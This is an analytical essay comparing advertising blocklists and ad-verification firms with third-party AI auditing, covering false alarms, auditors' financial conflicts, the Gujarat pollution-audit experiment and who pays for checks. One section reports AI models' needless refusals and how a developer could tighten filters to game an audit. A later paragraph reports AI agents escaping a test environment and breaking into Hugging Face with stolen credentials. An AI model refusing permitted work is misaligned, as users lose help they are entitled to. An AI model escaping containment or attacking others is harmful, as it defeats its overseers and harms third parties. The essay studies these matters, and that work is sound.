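The best-known estimate is that blocklists cost American news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019. CHEQ commissioned the study and carried it out with the University of Baltimore's business school. CHEQ had an interest in a high estimate because it competes with the "first-generation" verification firms it blamed in the study.

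The calculation starts from $12 billion of digital advertising on American news sites. It assumes that 80% of ads are subject to a blocklist, that 40% of the content is safe, and that lists wrongly block 57% of the safe content. Multiplying these gives:

$12 billion × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.57 = $2.2 billion

Without the 80%, the sum comes to $2.7 billion, which is close to the published total. The totals for Britain, Japan and Australia are also consistent with leaving it out. The American estimate is therefore about $600 million higher than the stated method would give.

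The assumptions are a bigger problem. The 57% appears to come from the single day in July 2019. The calculation also treats every blocked ad as lost revenue, but another advertiser can buy the space, probably for less. The publisher loses the difference in price, or the full price if the space goes unsold, and the study estimates neither. The figure has still been widely repeated. Andraos cited it to AdExchanger, which credited it to Stagwell, a marketing group that did not produce it.

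In spring 2020 advertisers added "coronavirus" to their blocklists just as large numbers of readers were turning to the news. UK newspapers and several trade bodies appealed to them to remove it (Research Live, *UK newspapers call on advertisers to remove blocklists*). Newsworks warned that the pandemic could cost the industry £50 million in three months (Netimperative, 2020). By 2026, The Media Leader was describing the £50 million as money that publishers had lost. Newsworks' head, Allan (2026), writes in *Advertiser blocklists spread during pandemic and have only got worse* that pandemic terms spread to hundreds and perhaps thousands of lists. That is good reason to think the losses were real, but the £50 million figure is still a forecast.

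Publishers that serve minorities can lose more than others from keyword blocking because blocklists include the ordinary words for their readers. CHEQ reports that lists blocked 73% of neutral or positive LGBTQ news over words such as "lesbian" and "same-sex". Classifiers may not solve this. Oracle's classifier flagged a New Yorker article about Black identity as crime, though Smith and colleagues had too few similar articles to tell whether this was part of a pattern.

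### Whether hard news harms brands

Avoiding the news would still make sense if appearing beside grim stories damaged the advertised brands. Stagwell (2024) tested this in a survey of almost 50,000 American adults. Its own polling company, HarrisX, conducted the interviews, according to Ad Fontes Media, which helped present the results. The Current reported that average purchase intent was 62% for ads beside news about Donald Trump, 61% beside news about Joe Biden, 62% beside entertainment and 64% beside sport. The survey found some effect among Republicans.

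Stagwell surveyed 22,116 adults in Britain and found much the same. The exception was Conservative voters, who slightly preferred brands that appeared beside business and sport, according to The Media Leader. A later survey of 9,876 adults in four Asian markets found no difference, but the South China Morning Post article describing it is sponsored. Stagwell sells marketing services and is campaigning for advertisers to return to news. Its surveys also record what people say they would buy, which may differ from what they actually buy.

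An academic experiment came closer to a real purchase. In *Attention spillovers from news to ads*, Simonov, Valletti and Veiga (2024) randomly paired news articles with ads, tracked participants' eyes as they read, and then had them choose between cash and vouchers for the advertised brands. Ads beside hard news worked at least as well as ads beside soft news, and people who gave more attention to an article also gave more attention to the ad next to it. The researchers received funding from Imperial College London's COVID-19 fund and the NET Institute, and access to eye-tracking technology from the company Lumen Research. Lumen and the advertising company Teads reached a similar conclusion in their own study of 900 Americans, according to Research Live's *Traditional news increases advertising attention, eye-tracking research finds*.

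All of this evidence is about journalism. Grewal, Vana and Stephen (2025) found in *Brands in Unsafe Places* that offensive content does hurt the brands beside it. In one of their experiments, 327 people saw a real brand's ad in one of three settings and then rated the brand. The average rating was 3.80 beside unsafe content, 4.47 beside negative but safe content, and 4.49 in a neutral setting. The researchers also analysed 6.7 million tweets about 86 brands caught up in public incidents. The tone of the tweets worsened afterwards, but by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

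Advertisers therefore have much more reason to avoid hate speech than sad news. A keyword list can't easily separate the two, because a racist rant and a report about racism use many of the same words.

### Obscene pages that passed the filters

The same tools can miss pages that almost any advertiser would want to avoid. Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology* (2024) began with a multinational company whose agency, DSP and verification firm had all told it that its campaigns were 100% brand safe. Adalytics found the company's ads on pages with obscene titles. It then found ads for hundreds of major brands on obscene or racist pages, mostly on Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopaedias. One page contained a racial slur 5,861 times and had it in the address, where even a simple keyword list should have caught it. Some of the brands told Adalytics that they were paying for keyword blocking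 and for checks before and after the ad loaded.

The IAS publisher tool that had exposed IAS's labels for bots also exposed its ratings of pages. IAS rated one page with a slur for a title "very low" risk in all seven categories, which appear to include hate speech. It rated another obscene page high risk for adult content, but gave the same rating to a CNN story about a space capsule. It rated an article about pumpkin spice lattes medium risk for alcohol. In 10 of 12 months, it rated the Washington Post's front page medium risk for violence at least once, which is less clearly a mistake because front pages often carry news of wars.

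DoubleVerify, in *Upholding Accuracy* (2024), called the results "manufactured" because Adalytics had searched for racist terms. It said the code in the screenshots belonged to tools it sells to publishers, and that Adalytics could not know how each advertiser had set its filters. An advertiser can put a site such as Fandom on an exceptions list, which overrides the ratings, or monitor bad placements without blocking them. IAS made similar points in *An Update for Customers and Partners Following a Recent Adalytics Report*.

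These replies weaken the claim that the filters failed on particular ads, but they do not explain IAS's ratings, which describe the page and do not depend on an advertiser's settings. DoubleVerify said it had correctly classified all the content it was shown, but its ratings do not appear in a page's code, so outsiders cannot check this.

As with the ads that reached bots, the examples do not show how common such placements are. Executives at DoubleVerify and Fandom said that the vast majority of ads on Fandom did not run beside such content, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media*. They are probably right, but both verification firms had advertised 100% suitable placements, and a handful of examples is enough to disprove that. Several advertisers also told Adalytics that the reports they received identified only websites,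 not individual pages, so they could not look for the bad pages themselves.

### How one filter blocks too much and too little

When unsuitable pages are rare, even a moderate rate of false alarms will produce far more wrong blocks than right ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pages are unsuitable, and a keyword list catches 80% of them but wrongly blocks 15% of the rest. The list would block 80 unsuitable pages and 1,485 suitable ones.

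| | Blocked | Left open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable pages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Suitable pages | 1,485 | 8,415 | 9,900 |
| All pages | 1,565 | 8,435 | 10,000 |

About 95% of the blocked pages are suitable. The advertiser gets a very different impression, because only 20 of the 8,435 pages left open are unsuitable. If its ads are spread evenly across those pages, 99.8% of them run beside suitable content, compared with 99% without the list. A single accuracy figure would not help here, because the list classifies 85% of the pages correctly, while a filter that blocked nothing would classify 99% correctly.

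Suppose someone photographs the ad on one of the 20 unsuitable pages, and the agency adds words to its blocklist in response. The longer list blocks 90% of unsuitable pages but also 25% of suitable ones. That is 10 more unsuitable pages and 990 more suitable pages than the shorter list blocked.

The advertiser hardly notices those 990, since it can spend the same budget on the thousands of pages that remain, but their publishers have lost a bidder. CHEQ calls this a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone who did not choose it. An agency could lose a client over an ad beside a racial slur, but it is unlikely to lose one over a rugby report that went without ads. This largely explains why lists survive even though the firms that supply them recommend something else. In a survey by the News Alliance, which The Media Leader belongs to, 47% of agencies and 42% of advertisers said they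 did not intend to relax their settings for news.

Publishers often cannot tell why a campaign is not running. An executive at the military news publisher Sightline Media told CHEQ that finding out was "just a guessing game". IAS now offers publishers a tool that shows how buyers block their pages, which should help.

False alarms also hurt advertisers, though they may not realise it. More than 100 brands paid to associate themselves with *Game of Thrones*, according to CHEQ, while keyword lists blocked ads on 66% of online articles about the show.

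### Needless refusals by AI models

An AI model raises a false alarm when it refuses a harmless request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original safety instructions, refused 38% outright and partly refused another 22%. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words, a problem they share with blocklists.

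*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 20 models on a much larger set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. The models therefore differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

Both tests use questions designed to cause false alarms, so their rates will be much higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic has measured refusals in real traffic for classifiers that screen its models' conversations for help with biological and other weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that an early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to bypass it but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of simulated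 attacks from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that refuses 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but its results include the refusal rate in ordinary use, which is missing from most of the argument about blocklists.

Even a 0.05% refusal rate can produce many mistakes. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that refused 0.05% of requests would refuse 50,000 a day. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous requests, the other 49,900 refusals would be errors.

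A model that refused every request would get full marks on an audit that scored only harmful answers, just as a tool that flagged all traffic as fake would get full marks on a test that used only bots. No developer would sell such a model, but a developer preparing for the audit could make its model's filters stricter, much as an agency adds words to a keyword blocklist, which would improve the model's score but give users less help.

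Developers have a reason to limit false alarms that ad agencies lack. A user whose request is refused is usually the developer's customer and may switch to a competitor, whereas a newspaper cannot opt out of an advertiser's blocklist. An auditor whose reputation depends only on the dangers it misses would not face that pressure. False alarms would also affect some users more than others. Virologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work looks like misuse, would be refused much more often than people asking for recipes.

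The main argument for accepting these false alarms is that some harms are bad enough to justify a great many of them. In the example of the 10,000 pages, the original list blocks about 19 good pages for each bad one, which is worthwhile only if one bad placement does more harm than 19 needless blocks. Some of the marketers who spoke to Adalytics would accept that, since they wanted no ads on the worst pages. The argument is far stronger when lives are at stake. If answering one dangerous question about a pathogen did as much expected harm as a million needless refusals, a model should refuse any pathogen question with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous.

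This reasoning holds only if the refusal prevents the harm, which it may not if the user can rephrase the question or find the answer elsewhere. The reasoning also has to be applied to each kind of harm separately, because a ratio that suits biological weapons would be absurd for swearing or questions about medicine doses. An auditor who accepted it would still need to count the harmless requests that a model refuses in each category to tell whether the protection justified those refusals.

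## Who pays and who owns the verifier

A verifier's strictness may depend on who pays it. DoubleVerify gets about 90% of its revenue from advertisers, who lose money when its checks fail. The rest comes from companies that sell advertising space, which prefer favorable results. In AI, the developer being evaluated often pays the evaluator and usually controls the access the evaluator needs.

### Where the money comes from

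*DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) breaks down DoubleVerify's third-quarter 2026 revenue of $205.6 million.

| Product | Who pays | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for use before buying an ad | Advertisers | $117.6 million | 57% |
| Measurement of ads after purchase | Advertisers | $69.1 million | 34% |
| Data on the quality of ad space | Platforms and publishers | $18.9 million | 9% |

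Most advertisers pay a fixed fee per thousand impressions. DoubleVerify earned $677 million from advertisers in 2025, or about seven cents per thousand ads measured. At that rate, checking a campaign of 100 million impressions would cost about $7,000. For pre-purchase tools, the advertiser owes the fee only on ads it then buys. It pays through its demand-side platform, which keeps a share and passes on the rest. Publishers and platforms have monthly or yearly contracts with a minimum payment, and pay extra for use beyond what the minimum covers.

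DoubleVerify has been growing by measuring more ads at a lower price. The table shows year-over-year changes. Both 2025 rows exclude an introductory deal with one large customer. The first 2025 row comes from *Delivered 11% Year-over-Year Revenue Growth to $188.6 Million*, 01net's copy of the company's results announcement.

| Period | Ads measured | Fee per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | +12% | −4% |
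| All of 2025 | +15% | −3% |
| First nine months of 2026 | +11% | −4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +11% | −2% |

Software does nearly all of DoubleVerify's checking, and the direct costs of its services, including the DSPs' share, came to 18% of revenue in 2025. It can therefore cut its price by a few percent and still afford to do the work. A falling price would be worrying if each check took up an expert's time, because the firm might then skimp on the checks.

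FouAnalytics, a rival of DoubleVerify, began offering unlimited verification for a flat $2 million a year in August 2026, according to Rijo. DoubleVerify's 100 largest customers paid it an average of $4.5 million each in 2025, though that may include services FouAnalytics doesn't sell. A verifier that charges a flat price also earns nothing extra from measuring more ads.

### What a fixed fee rewards

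DoubleVerify's new owner is Nielsen. Nielsen's chief executive, Karthik Rao, defended DoubleVerify's neutrality in an AdExchanger interview, *Nielsen’s The Ref*, arguing that neither company's earnings depend on how a campaign turns out.

A fixed fee gives DoubleVerify no direct reason to favor one verdict over another, because it charges the same rate whether it finds that 1% or 10% of a campaign's ads reached bots. But its total revenue still depends on how many ads its customers buy, and a strict filter can reduce that number. Suppose an advertiser has $10,000 to spend and ad space costs $5 per thousand impressions. The advertiser buys 2 million impressions, and DoubleVerify earns $140. A stricter filter leaves only better pages, which cost $5.50 per thousand impressions. The same budget now buys about 1.8 million impressions, and the fee falls to $127. The effect is small, and DoubleVerify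 could earn more instead if the advertiser likes the better pages enough to increase its budget.

Payments from both sides create a more obvious conflict. A publisher can pay DoubleVerify for data that helps it sell its ad space, while an advertiser pays DoubleVerify to check ads on the same site. DoubleVerify has a strong reason not to favour publishers, because it would risk the 91% of its revenue that comes from advertisers to protect the other 9%. However, platforms have influence out of proportion to their share of its revenue. DoubleVerify needs their agreement to connect its tools to their systems, and it sells its pre-purchase checks through DSPs owned by companies such as Google and Amazon. Its annual report names Google as both a partner and a competitor.

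Even on the advertiser's side, the person who reads the report may want good news. An agency that chose the placements gains little from telling its client that a tenth of the budget went to bots, and a marketing manager who has just defended that budget gains little from such a finding either.

DoubleVerify also sells optimisation, a service that helps advertisers buy better ads. In 2023 it bought Scibids, whose software adjusts an advertiser's bids, and in 2025 it bought Rockerbox, which estimates which ads led to sales. It now sells a product for YouTube campaigns that combines its checks with Scibids' software, and it says this product has cut the cost of good-quality ads by 20–30%. The same firm can therefore help choose an ad, check it, and estimate whether it worked.

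Suppose the firm's detector misses a certain kind of bot. That traffic looks like a bargain, so the bidding software buys more of it. If the final check uses the same detector, it counts those bots as people, and the client receives a report that the campaign has improved. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. A separate checker with a different detector might catch the mistake. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if it helped a developer train a model to pass its tests and then certified the result.

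### When leniency pays

A simple model shows when a checker would profit from going easy on a client. An honest but unwelcome report makes the client less likely to renew its contract. A lenient report avoids that loss but carries some chance of exposure, which would bring fines, lawsuits or the loss of other clients. Leniency pays if:

lost chance of renewal × value of the contract > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

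Suppose an honest report would cut the chance of renewing a contract worth $5 million to the verifier from 90% to 50%. Honesty would then cost the verifier an expected $2 million, which is 40% of $5 million. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the penalty for exposure has to exceed $40 million ($2 million divided by 5%) for leniency to cost more than honesty on average.

| Lost chance of renewal | Value of contract | Chance of exposure | Penalty needed to deter leniency |
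|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | $5 million | 5% | $40 million |
| 40 points | $5 million | 20% | $10 million |
| 40 points | $15 million | 5% | $120 million |
| 1 point | $4.5 million | 5% | $0.9 million |

The third row is a client that would have stayed for three years at $5 million a year. The last row uses DoubleVerify's average yearly revenue from its 100 largest customers and assumes that a harsh report barely affects renewal. That assumption may be realistic for a verification firm, since an advertiser has little reason to drop a checker for finding bots on someone else's website.

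DoubleVerify has a lot to lose if it is lenient, because a scandal over one client could drive away many of the other 2,500. A small AI auditor has less at stake. Suppose it has three clients that each pay $5 million a year. If exposure put it out of business, it would lose $15 million a year, and those losses would take almost three years to reach the necessary penalty of $40 million. It could not pay a fine that large either. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% would work better, because it would cut the necessary penalty to $10 million.

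It is hard to know how much business a verifier loses after a public accusation. Adalytics published its study of bots in March 2025, and its accusation against DoubleVerify was widely covered. DoubleVerify still reported that customers who left that year had accounted for less than 5% of the previous year's advertiser revenue, and its total revenue grew by 14%. Clients may have believed its rebuttal or seen no better alternative.

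A client's ordinary business decisions can hurt a verifier more. In February 2025, a month before the Adalytics study, DoubleVerify's shares fell 36% in one day after weak results and a disappointing forecast. Its chief executive told analysts that one of its largest customers had sharply cut its spending to save money, according to PPC Land (2026). A verifier with only a few clients would be far more exposed to such cuts.

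In the model, a checker decides whether to lie by calculating the gain. Many people would report the truth even at a loss, and others may favour a client without noticing. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may be consciously or unconsciously biased when they compete for contracts from the companies they examine. A penalty for exposure may do little about unconscious bias, because the auditor does not think there is anything to hide.

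### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when clients no longer choose or pay their auditors. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. Each factory normally hires its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke.

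Factories were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened under rules that already looked strict. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed false reports.

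The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

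Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings under both systems, which allowed the researchers to compare the auditors' honesty.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for smoke particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for smoke particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

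"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for smoke particles, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking too good. The new system greatly reduced this practice but did not end it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at factories under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

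Factories under the new system also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

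The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution at factories under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also support each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with the repeat readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

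Ad verification already avoids the worst feature of Gujarat's old system, since ad buyers pay for most of it. But it lacks the repeat readings, because nobody regularly checks a random sample of DoubleVerify's labels against visitors whose identity is certain. Adalytics does something similar when it can get bot records, but without random sampling or the firms' cooperation.

AI auditing looks more like Gujarat's old system, because the developer often chooses and pays the evaluator. Random assignment would be harder in AI, because there are few evaluators and they specialise in different risks. Repeat checks seem easier to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. Paying evaluators for accuracy would work only for tests with known right answers.

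### How the largest firms changed hands

Three of the largest ad verification suppliers have closed or changed owners since 2024. Oracle shut its advertising business, including its verification services, in September 2024. A year later Novacap, a private equity firm, agreed to buy IAS for about $1.9 billion. Nielsen agreed to buy DoubleVerify for about $2.15 billion in August 2026 and completed the purchase at the end of November.

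The sales may have happened partly because investors wanted faster growth than verification could provide. AdExchanger's *Nielsen Is Acquiring DoubleVerify For $2.15 Billion* describes verification as infrastructure and notes that DoubleVerify's revenue grew only 3% in the second quarter of 2026. Private owners don't have to satisfy stock market investors every quarter, so they could find it easier to invest in better detection or to lose a customer over an honest report. They can also cut costs with less public scrutiny.

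Having fewer suppliers could make the remaining ones either stricter or more careless, because clients have fewer alternatives whether they're unhappy with a strict report or with poor work. In the model above, this means a verifier loses less business by being honest, but it also loses less by doing poor work. DoubleVerify and IAS still compete with specialists such as HUMAN Security and Zefr, and with the platforms' own tools, so advertisers have more than two choices for at least some kinds of checks.

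The public will also learn less about both firms. The figures for DoubleVerify's revenue by product and the change in its fees come from accounts it had to publish as a listed company. Rijo reports that the company will stop publishing these accounts now that the sale has closed. Advertisers can still ask for such figures in their contracts, but researchers and smaller customers probably won't get them.

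Private ownership affects the two firms' independence to different degrees. Novacap has no stake in buying or selling ads, as AdExchanger points out, so IAS can still credibly claim to be neutral as long as that remains true. Nielsen, however, is part of the advertising business. It measures television audiences, and buyers and networks use its figures to set ad prices.

### Nielsen's two definitions of independence

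Rao gave AdExchanger two definitions of independence. The one Rao called "the definition that matters" requires that a company not manage advertising space and have no direct ties, through ownership or otherwise, to companies that do. The other requires a company to be open about its methods, so that people can understand and audit them.

Nielsen meets the part about managing advertising space. That matters because a checker owned by a television network would profit directly from approving the network's ads. The part about ties is harder to meet. Paramount, which sells television advertising, signed a multi-year contract with Nielsen in 2025. According to a study that PPC Land cites, Nielsen takes 85–90% of the US market for national television measurement, which is worth $1.5–2 billion a year. Nielsen's share is roughly $1.3–1.8 billion, much of it presumably from networks. By comparison,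 DoubleVerify earned $71 million from ad sellers in 2025.

This could matter when DoubleVerify checks ads on streaming television, one of its fastest-growing businesses. If it finds that many of a network's streaming ads reached bots, it will be reporting a problem with an important customer of its parent, Nielsen. There is no evidence that Nielsen has interfered with such findings, and it has owned DoubleVerify for less than a week. Rao holds that Nielsen meets the definition about advertising space, which suggests that payments from networks do not count as direct ties. If so, the definition would miss this conflict.

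DoubleVerify had ties to ad sellers before the purchase. At the time of its 2025 annual report, its board included NBCUniversal's head of television marketing and the chief executive of Audacy, a radio company. These ties were less direct than a large contract would be, because directors do not classify individual ads.

Openness about methods lets outsiders find mistakes, whatever caused them. Whether a company publishes its methods is a separate question from whether it has a conflict of interest. DoubleVerify cannot disclose all its detection methods without helping bot operators, so advertisers rely on accreditation by the Media Rating Council. The council withdrew its approval of Nielsen's television ratings in 2021 and later restored it in part.

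Neither definition covers the loss of a second opinion. Advertisers used to buy audience figures from Nielsen and checks from DoubleVerify, then compare them. DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, has said the combined company will produce "a single currency" covering both audience size and the quality of an ad's surroundings. Rao is right that this would spare advertisers from reconciling two sets of data, but a mismatch can be the first sign that one set is wrong, and a company that owns both can resolve it before any customer sees it.

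DoubleVerify will keep its name and run independently of Nielsen's other businesses, according to afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026). Separate management could protect its findings from pressure, but it may be hard to maintain alongside Rao's plan to join the companies' data and make DoubleVerify the "middle layer" between Nielsen's planning tools and its audience figures. An advertiser could test the separation by asking who can change a DoubleVerify finding before the client receives it, and whether those people's pay depends on Nielsen's sales to networks.

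### Financial ties in AI auditing

AI evaluators are generally funded by a mix of payments from frontier developers and donations, according to Brundage and colleagues. Donations avoid the most direct conflict of interest, although a donor may also own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest other possible payers, such as insurers and regulators, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence about which would work.

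An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on that developer's goodwill. Developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily and can refuse to provide the next model. An evaluator that loses access may also lose its research, its influence and eventually its donors. In the leniency model, the contract's value would include everything that depends on access, even if the fee is zero. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may feel pressure to soften a finding to keep their access.

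In a LessWrong post, Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, discussed several kinds of outside risk assessment. One reader replied that assessors must choose between access and integrity, and compared them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that kept quiet about fraud at Enron because, in the reader's account, Enron was too big a client to lose. Arthur Andersen would have passed a version of Nielsen's test that ignored client payments, because it did not sell energy.

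Buck agreed that the tension was worrying but said Redwood was mostly not in that position. Redwood would not want to lose its official relationships with developers, but it could continue without them. So organisations vary a good deal in how much they depend on developers. This dependence matters most when an assessor publishes its conclusion but not the private evidence behind it, because readers then have to trust the assessor's judgement instead of checking the reasoning themselves.

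An assessor could give a low score to any developer that refuses access. Otherwise, a developer that knows it would do badly is better off revealing nothing. But as Buck explains, the score may be wrong. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers, originally gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said this made the ratings less credible.

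Auditors can also have a financial tie to a developer if they own its shares. Many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them while working for developers, which often pay staff partly in shares. Suppose a former employee joins an audit firm while still holding $2 million of a developer's shares. If a critical report would lower the share price by 3%, that auditor would lose $60,000 by publishing it. Shares in a competitor would create the opposite incentive. Unlike a fee, these holdings don't appear in the audit contract, so readers would know about them only if the auditor disclosed them.

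Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period when people move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Disclosure takes little effort and would help readers judge a report, but an auditor who owns shares in the developer would still have an incentive to favor it. Selling the shares would remove that incentive, though former employees may not be free to sell shares in a private company.

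Strict rules are difficult because there are so few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR at 21–50 staff and Apollo Research at 15–20. By comparison, DoubleVerify alone had 1,231 employees at the end of 2025. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public money, so it does not need developers' fees, though it still needs their cooperation.

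A rule that excluded anyone who had worked for or taken money from any AI developer could leave too few qualified auditors. A narrower rule could bar people only from auditing companies in which they hold shares or that recently employed them. Even that might leave conflicts of interest in a small field, where auditors may hope to work soon for the developers they audit.

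## Why anyone buys an independent check

DoubleVerify has more than 2,500 customers, and no law made them hire it. Advertisers pay for checks because they lose money, and sometimes damage their reputations, when their ads go wrong. A frontier developer would bear only part of the harm its models might do, so it has less reason to pay for a thorough check. Illinois will require the largest developers to buy an independent audit every year from 2028. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, but few employers have published them.

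### What advertisers get for the fee

Suppose an advertiser spends $1 million on ads at $5 per thousand impressions, which buys 200 million impressions. DoubleVerify charges an average of about seven cents per thousand, so checking them all costs $14,000, or 1.4% of the budget. The check pays for itself if it saves the advertiser from paying for more than 1.4% of those impressions.

Catching easily detected bots wouldn't justify that fee, because DoubleVerify estimates that they account for well below 1% of automated ad buying. The saving has to come from catching disguised bots or ads that never appeared on a screen, and the amount of both probably varies a lot between campaigns. An advertiser that buys space from a few large newspapers may get little for its $14,000, while one that buys from thousands of obscure websites could save many times that amount.

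The value of avoiding embarrassment is harder to estimate. Marks & Spencer and HSBC stopped advertising on YouTube in 2017 because they were worried about their reputations, not about a few wasted impressions. The $14,000 fee would be worth paying if it cut the chance of a $1 million embarrassment by 1.4 percentage points. Few marketing managers could estimate that chance, but the fee is small enough that they may pay it without trying to.

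The check also protects the person who bought the ads. If an ad appears beside a racist video, a manager who paid for a well-known check can tell the board that the company took precautions, instead of having to explain why it didn't spend 1.4% of the budget on one. This works even if the check is mediocre, as long as the board has heard of the firm that did it.

### Findings or a certificate

An advertiser may want accurate findings, or it may want something to show other people, such as a certificate. An advertiser that wanted findings would pay more for a stricter checker, ask exactly where each ad ran, and use the answers to claim refunds. One that wanted something to show would choose the cheapest checker that everyone accepts.

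The evidence on which motive dominates is indirect. DoubleVerify earns 57% of its revenue from tools that advertisers use before they buy an ad, to change which ads they get. An advertiser that wanted only a reassuring report could have bought the measurement alone. Some advertisers have also gone to Adalytics for a second opinion, which they would have little reason to do if they wanted only reassurance.

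Other behaviour points to the certificate as a reason advertisers buy. The Wall Street Journal reported that ad buyers rarely seek refunds for bots. Several advertisers had been accepting reports that listed websites but not individual pages. Most of DoubleVerify's customers stayed after Adalytics accused it of missing obvious bots. Each of these facts has another possible explanation, but together they suggest that advertisers do want protection but seldom pay to find out how good it is. If so, the wish for a certificate affects how accurate the check has to be more than it affects whether advertisers buy one.

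The factories in Gujarat had much less reason than advertisers to want an accurate check. The law required them to buy pollution audits, and they paid too little for the audits to be done properly. An inaccurate audit did them no harm because other people breathed the smoke, whereas an advertiser loses at least some money when its verification company is wrong.

### When the harm falls on someone else

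AI developers fall somewhere between the advertiser and the factory. A developer whose model fails its customers will lose business, but the worst failures could hurt people who never dealt with the company.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-source AI software, reported that an unknown party was attacking it. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had escaped a test environment and broken in with stolen credentials. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) describes the incident and adds that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged dangerous and unlawful actions by their own agents. OpenAI's agents were in a test, so no customer could have prevented the attack by insisting on a check before buying.

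Suppose an audit costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected saving is $10 million, so the audit is well worth its price to society. But if the developer would pay for only 5% of the damage, the audit saves it an expected $500,000, and it has no financial reason to buy. It would have to expect to bear 20% of the damage to break even. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so its share is likely to be smallest in the largest disasters.

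The developer might still buy a cheaper audit to reassure customers or politicians. It would then be buying a certificate, and would care much less than an advertiser does whether the findings are right.

### Customers, insurers and investors

Business customers could supply some of the missing demand. A hospital that licenses an AI model has good reason to ask whether the model gives dangerous advice or leaks patient records. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because its patients are no more exposed to that risk than anyone else. OpenAI's pilot of suitability checks in ChatGPT similarly covers only what worries advertisers.

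The law firm Cooley advises that independent audits can increase confidence among customers, investors and regulators, and can catch weaknesses before they lead to a lawsuit. It also warns that an audit report may become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in court. Cooley sells advice on such audits, so readers should discount its optimism about the benefits somewhat. A developer can use a clean report in its defense, but the warning gives it a real reason to avoid a searching audit if it has the choice, because the other side can use any problem the audit finds.

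Historically, insurers are the strongest candidates for the missing buyer. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago, later Underwriters Laboratories (UL), to test electrical products that were burning down buildings even though their makers insisted they were safe. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) offers UL as a model for AI. Both writers are founders of a company that sells AI assurance. Within limits, the precedent is a good one, because an insurer that pays for fire damage wants to know which products cause fires and loses money when a certificate is wrong.

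For this to work in AI, somebody has to insure the harm. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making liability insurance compulsory for developers, so that insurers would have their own capital at stake when they assess the risk. The proposal is meant to create demand among insurers, and doesn't show that they are asking for audits now. The same essay describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers, whose certification would help a company defend itself in court. That would give developers a reason to buy, but they would only need the certification, and whether it meant anything would depend on how strictly the state supervised the verifiers.

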